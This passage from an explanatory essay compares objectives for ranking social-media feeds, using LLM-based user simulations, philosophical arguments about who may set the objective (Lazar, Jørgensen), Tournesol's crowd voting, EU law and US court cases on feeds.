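Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, used 500 simulated users to study how a new ranking would change who follows whom across a platform, which no experiment on a few thousand volunteers can show. They based each user on a real respondent to an American election survey and used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to generate the user's posts, reposts and follows. Each timeline held five posts from followed accounts and five popular posts from strangers.

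The simulated network soon developed the problems people complain about in real ones. About 92% of follows were between users on the same political side, a tenth of users had at least three quarters of all followers, and more partisan users had slightly more influence. The researchers then tried six remedies, in stronger forms than any company is likely to adopt.

| Remedy | Follows across political lines | Most followers any user had | Advantage of partisan users |
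|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 203 | Slight |
| Strangers' posts in order of time | No improvement | 56 | Larger |
| Fewer widely reposted posts | No clear change | 132 | No clear change |
| More posts from the other side | Little change | 188 | Little change |
| More posts with bridging language | 13% | 168 | Much smaller |
| Hidden repost and follower counts | Little change | 190 | Little change |
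| Hidden user profiles | Little change | 192 | Little change |

Chronological order spread attention much more evenly but gave partisan users more influence, perhaps because extreme posts stand out when only time decides the order. Promoting bridging language was the only remedy that greatly reduced partisan users' advantage, but it concentrated attention slightly more on a few high-scoring posts. It used the same family of classifiers as *Uprank Bridging*.

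Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problem may lie in how reposts build networks, and that changing the ranking may not be enough. They say their basic platform has no recommendation algorithm, but half of every timeline consisted of popular posts from strangers, which is a simple engagement ranking. Their conclusion is best supported for political separation, which persisted even after they removed that ranking.

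The bigger doubt is whether a language model behaves like a person. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, gave 13,835 simulated users feeds of 40 real posts. Adding two news posts at random places led to 0.23 reactions to news per feed, and adding four led to 0.36. Putting two at the top led to 1.62, seven times as many as putting two at random places. But real Reddit users chose the post in first place less than twice as often as the post in ninth.

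Li and colleagues checked their results for adding news against an experiment on people and found a similar pattern. They had no such check for moving the news to the top. Their simulation gives researchers a good reason to test *Add News* with the news placed higher, but it doesn't show how much difference that would make to real users.

### The objectives compared

No single experiment has covered every objective, so the table below combines the side-by-side results with those of separate tests. The figures come from different platforms and years, so they are only roughly comparable. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* appears under civic values because it scores a post's wording, and *Add News* appears under quality scores because it relies on ratings of news outlets.

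| Objective | What it needs to measure | Who sets it | Known effects | Cost in engagement | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Clicks, replies, viewing time | The platform, through its weights | More anger and hostility than a chronological feed on Twitter; a conservative shift in opinions on X | None, by design, though other rankings increased time on X | Clickbait, provocation, fishing for replies |
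| Long-run retention | Whether users return over months | The platform | Tends to favour better-quality posts; can't separate satisfaction from habit | Sometimes a short-term loss | Hard for authors; a platform can exploit habit |
| Newest first | Posting times | The platform sets the order; users pick the accounts | Calmer on Twitter; more untrustworthy sources on Facebook; no detectable change in polarization | Time down 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram | Posting often, and at busy hours |
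| Equal space per account | Who wrote each post | The platform | Untested | Unknown | Opening extra accounts |
| Survey answers | What users say about single posts | The platform picks the question; users answer it | More posts that people rate highly; attacks on opponents can remain | None in a short test on Facebook videos | A company can choose a convenient question |
| Quality scores | Traits that make a post or source good for any viewer | The platform or outside raters | Less clickbait; adding news cut polarization by 0.044 SD but worsened experience | Often a loss at first and a gain later | Imitating the signs of quality |
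| Approval across groups | How each side responds, or would respond | The platform picks the groups; their members judge | Useful notes on X, but few and late; no clear effect on polarization as a feed | Time on X down by a sixth; no clear change on Facebook or Reddit | Coordinated ratings, bland crowd-pleasers |
| Civic or moral values | How well each post fits a written definition | Whoever writes the definition | About 2 degrees more warmth towards opponents after a week on X; polarization down 0.042 SD over four months | Time up on X, down on Facebook and Reddit | Hostility in polite words |
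| The user's own choice | What each user asks for | The user, within the options on offer | Feeds closer to users' wishes, but very few people use the controls | Depends on what people choose | Mass reporting, if it affects other people's feeds |

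## Who has the right to set the objective?

A company could find the ranking with the best effects and still have no right to impose it. Suppose a platform adopts the most promising ranking from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, and 200 million people become slightly less hostile to their political opponents. A user could welcome that result but object that nobody authorised the company to change people's political feelings.

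In *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar imagines an AI system that governs all public communication online, serves everyone's interests and treats everyone fairly. He argues that people would still have to ask what gives the system the right to rule. The main candidates for the right to set a feed's objective are the platform's owner, the state and the public.

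### Owners, states and voters

Newspaper editors decide what goes on the front page, and few people think readers or ministers should vote on it. Editorial freedom also protects readers, because a government can't easily control the news when many editors make their own decisions. A platform's owner can claim the same freedom and add that users accepted the platform's terms when they joined.

A feed differs from a front page in ways that weaken this claim. Anyone can read a newspaper's front page and criticise it, but each user sees only their own feed. People can sue a newspaper over what it prints, while American law largely protects platforms from lawsuits over what users post. Readers can also change newspapers without losing touch with friends, which can happen when users leave a platform.

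Lazar doubts that users' consent gives the owner enough authority. Once most people are on a network, refusing its terms only cuts off the person who refuses. A platform also affects people who never agreed to anything, such as someone its users harass.

An elected government can claim to act for everyone a feed affects, including people who don't use it. Governments already regulate railways, banks and broadcasters. But people need public debate partly to criticise their government, and Lazar considers states the biggest threat to fair communication as well as its main guarantor. A government's rules can also affect people it doesn't represent. When a company applies a European rule worldwide to save money, it changes the feeds of people who have no vote in Europe.

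The public could also decide directly. From 2009 Facebook let users vote on changes to its general policies, but a result bound the company only if 30% of users took part. In December 2012 about 670,000 people voted, and most opposed a plan to abolish the votes. Turnout was below 1%, so Facebook abolished the votes anyway.

A randomly chosen panel that hears evidence and deliberates would avoid the turnout problem, but the company could still choose the panel's questions and ignore its answers. Lazar warns of "participation theater" and gives Meta's Oversight Board as an example. The board reviews Meta's moderation decisions independently, but Meta decides what the board may consider and how to carry out its rulings.

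### Lazar's theory of communicative justice

Theories of free expression mostly concern when powerful institutions should leave speakers alone. Lazar thinks these theories can't guide ranking, because a platform has to put some post first. Attention is scarce, so he treats its distribution as a question of justice. He asks what a ranking should aim at, who may set that aim and how they should use that power.

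He wants platforms to serve interests that people have whatever their politics. Some are individual, such as being heard, learning, finding a community and being entertained. The main collective one is "civic robustness", which is the public's ability to come together, hold the powerful to account and create the conditions for joint action. He credits newest-first feeds with avoiding judgments about posts, but rejects them because users have to do the filtering and platforms lose the chance to direct many people's attention to the same problem.

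Lazar also wants platforms to share attention fairly. For people who post, he adapts the philosopher John Rawls's principle for jobs: talent and effort may affect who gets an audience, but morally irrelevant facts such as race should not. For readers, his priority is that platforms should not serve people worse because they belong to a disadvantaged group. These aims can conflict. Showing a hundred beginners' videos about diabetes might spread attention more evenly, but patients would learn more from one experienced doctor. Lazar gives neither aim automatic priority, so a platform could favour the doctor if patients gained enough.

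He would have elected governments set a broad mandate but stay out of day-to-day ranking. Independent public bodies like the BBC could carry out the mandate, as could private companies once regulation had ended their reliance on engagement and tracking. Until then, he gives temporary authority to a company that sincerely pursues these aims, because nobody else can do the job. It would have to publish its rules in advance, apply them consistently and let outsiders audit the effects. It could not refuse the mandate by calling its ranking self-expression, since the ranking governs relations between other people.

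It is hard to say how specific the mandate should be. A mandate to help people learn would leave a company free to give comments almost any weight, but one that fixed the weights would give ministers the operational control that Lazar wants to keep from them.

In *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, a set of comments on Lazar's lectures, the philosopher Renée Jørgensen (2023) thinks he starts in the wrong place. She starts with what the governed need to avoid oppression, and only then asks who may limit those things and why. Her approach also covers harms that no ruler causes, as when many people's uncoordinated choices leave one group unheard.

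Lazar contrasts software, whose designers must create every option, with law, which can set basic conditions and then leave people alone. Jørgensen replies that law creates options too. Until 1974, for example, American women were not eligible for credit in their own names. She concludes that people have a right to the "algorithmic city". Like the residents of a real city, they should be able to help shape it as well as use it.

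She favours a variety of feeds whose users can influence the rules. Lazar is more sceptical of letting each user choose ranking software. A well-informed public is a shared good, and choices that suit each user separately may together leave the public badly informed.

Philosophers also disagree about what people who post can demand. According to Lazar, Joshua Cohen and Archon Fung defend a fair opportunity to speak but not a right to have others listen. Lazar thinks people have a claim to a first hearing from some suitable audience, though they can forfeit it by what they say. Brown (2024) argues that users have a moral right to an equal opportunity to reach others. The total number of views limits what any such right can deliver. If users each look at 200 posts a day and write two, the average post gets 100 views however the feed is ranked, and a platform can give one post more views only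 by giving others fewer.

### Can a crowd agree on a ranking?

Tournesol, a project run by a Swiss association, asks the public which YouTube videos deserve a wider audience. Contributors compare two videos and move a slider to show which one they would recommend more widely, and how strongly. In *Tournesol*, Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) explain that they chose comparisons because people use rating scales differently. With ratings, a maths video with strict reviewers might score lower than a less reliable video with lenient ones.

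Even a few honest contributors can give rankings that do not combine into a single order. Suppose three people rank a lecture, a news report and a comedy sketch.

| Contributor | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Lecture | News | Comedy |
| Ben | News | Comedy | Lecture |
| Chloe | Comedy | Lecture | News |

Two of the three prefer the lecture to the news, two prefer the news to the comedy, and two prefer the comedy to the lecture. Whichever video goes first, a majority prefers a specific other video to it. *The Strong Maximum Circulation Algorithm* (2023), a paper on combining rankings, notes that votes in such a cycle give no principled reason to prefer any of the options.

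The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem is general. With three or more options, no method based only on people's rankings can always produce a consistent order and also meet these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the final order does too.
- The final order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

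Tournesol falls outside Arrow's theorem because it also uses the strength of people's preferences, but it then has to compare that strength between people. If each contributor gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their third, the lecture, the news and the comedy tie on 3 points each. If Ana doubles her points, the lecture wins with 5, ahead of the news on 4 and the comedy on 3. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes how Tournesol's software handles this. It picks the 100 most active contributors who meet a minimum level of trust, and adjusts everyone else's scores to match their scale.

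Somebody also has to decide whose judgments count. Tournesol trusts people with email addresses from institutions where fake accounts are hard to create, such as the World Health Organization, but not people with ordinary Gmail addresses. In 2021 Hoang and colleagues acknowledged that this shut out most potential contributors. Members can now vouch for each other, and untrusted people get a small vote. On each video, untrusted votes can total at most 2 plus a tenth of the trusted votes.

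If 20 fully trusted people and 100 untrusted people publicly judge a video, the untrusted group shares 4 votes, or 0.04 votes each. If the group grows to 10,000, it still shares 4 votes. This cap protects the ranking from large numbers of fake accounts, but it limits real people who are untrusted just as much. Contributors who fear retaliation can judge a video privately, but their vote then counts half as much.

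Tournesol's designers chose these numbers, the list of trusted email addresses and the question that contributors answer. Before any public vote on ranking, someone has to make similar decisions about who may vote, on what and with how much weight. Tournesol publishes its code, so people can at least examine the designers' decisions and argue with them.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 lets platforms choose the objective but attaches conditions. Under Article 27, platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommendations in plain language, including which criteria matter most and why. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that does not use profiling. Profiling is automated analysis of personal data to assess things such as someone's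 interests.

Neither article requires a platform to publish its weights or to make the unprofiled feed the default. That feed doesn't have to be chronological, so a platform could still rank it by engagement by showing whatever is most popular among all users.

A user's choice of feed also has to last. In October 2025 the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom won a case against Meta in Amsterdam. The court ordered the company to keep Dutch users on the unprofiled feed once they had chosen it, instead of returning them to the profiled one.

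Clearer labels could make disclosure more useful. *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* (Edelson, 2025) proposes "feed cards", modelled on nutrition labels. A card would show how much a feed favours active engagement over passive viewing, narrow interests over broad appeal, unfamiliar content over familiar, and new posts over old. Edelson and her colleagues used patents, leaked documents and company posts to classify five platforms in this way. The cards would help people compare feeds, but would not show which one is good for them.

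The Act comes closest to regulating the objective in its rules on risk. Each year the largest platforms must assess the risks their systems pose to elections, public debate and well-being, among other things, and reduce those risks, if necessary by changing the ranking. Independent auditors check their compliance, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

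### Is a ranking a form of speech?

In the United States, the owner's claim to be an editor has constitutional force, because the First Amendment limits the government's power over speech. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws to stop large platforms from suppressing posts because of their political views. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court returned the challenges to both laws to the lower courts, because those courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority wrote that a platform engages in expression when it compiles a feed according to its own content rules, and that a state may not interfere just to get a better balance of views. The Florida case is still unresolved. In June 2026 Techdirt, a technology-policy blog, reported that the judge had refused to decide it for either side without a trial.

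The Supreme Court left open whether the same protection covers a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. California's law on "addictive feeds", SB 976, raises that question because it stops platforms from giving minors a feed personalised from their past behaviour unless a parent agrees. Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked a federal court to block it.

*Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Judge Edward Davila refused to block the law on 5 August 2026. He accepted that a decision to ban posts about self-harm expresses a value, but he called a personalised feed "merely a mirror" of what users seem to be interested in. A platform recommends cat videos because it predicts that the user will watch them, not because its directors think cats are good.

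A feed reflects the platform's choices as well as its users' behaviour, because the platform decides which behaviour to reward. Facebook once gave a substantial comment 30 times the weight of a like, and other weights would have shown the same users different posts. It is less clear that choosing such a weight is speech, since it need not communicate any view to the person reading the feed. Putting a cat video first, for example, probably expresses no opinion about cats. Real feeds also combine predictions of behaviour with quality scores and moderation rules, so a court would have to work out which part a law restricts.

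Under Davila's distinction, a company that ranks by its own written civic values has a stronger claim to constitutional protection than one that ranks only for clicks. States might therefore be able to restrict engagement ranking but not require a civic ranking in its place. A company could also add a few content rules to its formula to strengthen its legal position.

The dispute is now before a federal appeals court, where some of the law's opponents rely on users' rights instead of the companies'. *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026) explains the position of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, which argues that teenagers have their own right to receive other people's speech and that recommendations help them find it. Because the posts are certainly expression, this argument doesn't depend on whether the ranking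 is too.

New York passed a similar law in 2024, the SAFE for Kids Act. It takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises the rules, and she published a draft in September 2025.

Appeals courts elsewhere sided with states in 2026. In June, as Techdirt reported critically, the Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio on a law restricting minors' use of social media. On 14 October the Eleventh Circuit let Florida enforce a law, separate from the one in *Moody*, that bans accounts for children under 14 and requires parental consent at 14 and 15. The judges found that the law probably doesn't discriminate by content and doesn't burden much more speech than it needs to, according to White (2026) in *Florida wins key ruling allowing it to enforce a law*. The case now returns to the lower court.

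Florida's law restricts accounts, but it is relevant to ranking because it covers only platforms that use both algorithms and at least one of several addictive features. A platform could therefore avoid the law by giving up either the algorithms or all of those features.

### Bans, choices and measured results

California's ban is fairly easy to check, but it targets personalisation instead of the engagement objective. Without a parent's consent, a platform can't use a teenager's behaviour to predict which posts the teenager would call worth their time, but it could still show every teenager the most-clicked posts in the country.

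A rule that requires platforms to offer users a choice, as in the EU and in Australia's new law, accommodates people who want different things. But most ranking controls are used by no more than a few percent of users, so the platform's default would still determine what nearly everyone sees.

*Better Feeds*, a March 2025 report from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls for openness about how platforms design their feeds, meaningful choices with protective defaults, and publicly audited assessments of long-term effects. A law along these lines could let platforms rank however they liked, provided they measured and disclosed how the ranking affected people.

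Holdback experiments of a year or more could supply the measurements. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, most platforms don't run any for longer than three months. Large platforms could easily spare enough users, but small ones would struggle. A platform with 500,000 users that held back 1% of them could compare 5,000 people with 5,000 others. That would reliably detect effects of about 0.06 SD or larger, but ranking changes usually alter well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 SD. The experiments would also miss effects that reach every user, such as politicians writing angrier posts.

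An auditor would also need to check how companies select their results, because the winner among many experiments often wins partly by luck. The Knight-Georgetown Institute suggests using one part of the data to pick the winner and another to measure its effect.

Somebody still has to choose which outcomes to measure, and a bad rule about outcomes could do harm. MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026) describes an Arkansas law, under challenge in October, that would ban any algorithm or design feature that could cause a user's suicide, an eating disorder, a drug purchase or an addiction to social media. No large platform can be sure its ranking will never contribute to one of these outcomes, so its safest response might be to demote all posts on these subjects, including those by people recovering from eating disorders. A duty to publish average effects would put less pressure on platforms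 to demote such posts.

### When governments steer attention

The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *Amplification and Its Discontents* describes a popular argument for regulation, that platforms aren't responsible for what users say but are responsible for what they choose to amplify. A government that regulates amplification can still censor users, because limiting a post's reach can silence it without deleting it. In Narayanan's simulation, a 20% cut in the chance that users noticed a reshared post reduced its reach to a tenth.

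The R Street Institute's *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* warns that too much regulation of curation invites government control over the flow of information. The danger depends on the rule. Officials can hardly favour one political view by requiring platforms to offer a feed without profiling, but they could do so far more easily if they decided what counts as damage to public debate, since a minister might apply that phrase to a strike or a corruption story. Lawmakers could reduce the danger by specifying the outcomes in law, having independent researchers measure them, and giving officials no power over particular posts or topics.

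Leaving everything to the owner does not prevent steering either. Lazar notes that Twitter seems to have pushed its chief executive's posts to the top of people's feeds after he complained of getting too little attention. An owner could also adjust the ranking privately to please a government, and citizens would then have no law to read or challenge in court.
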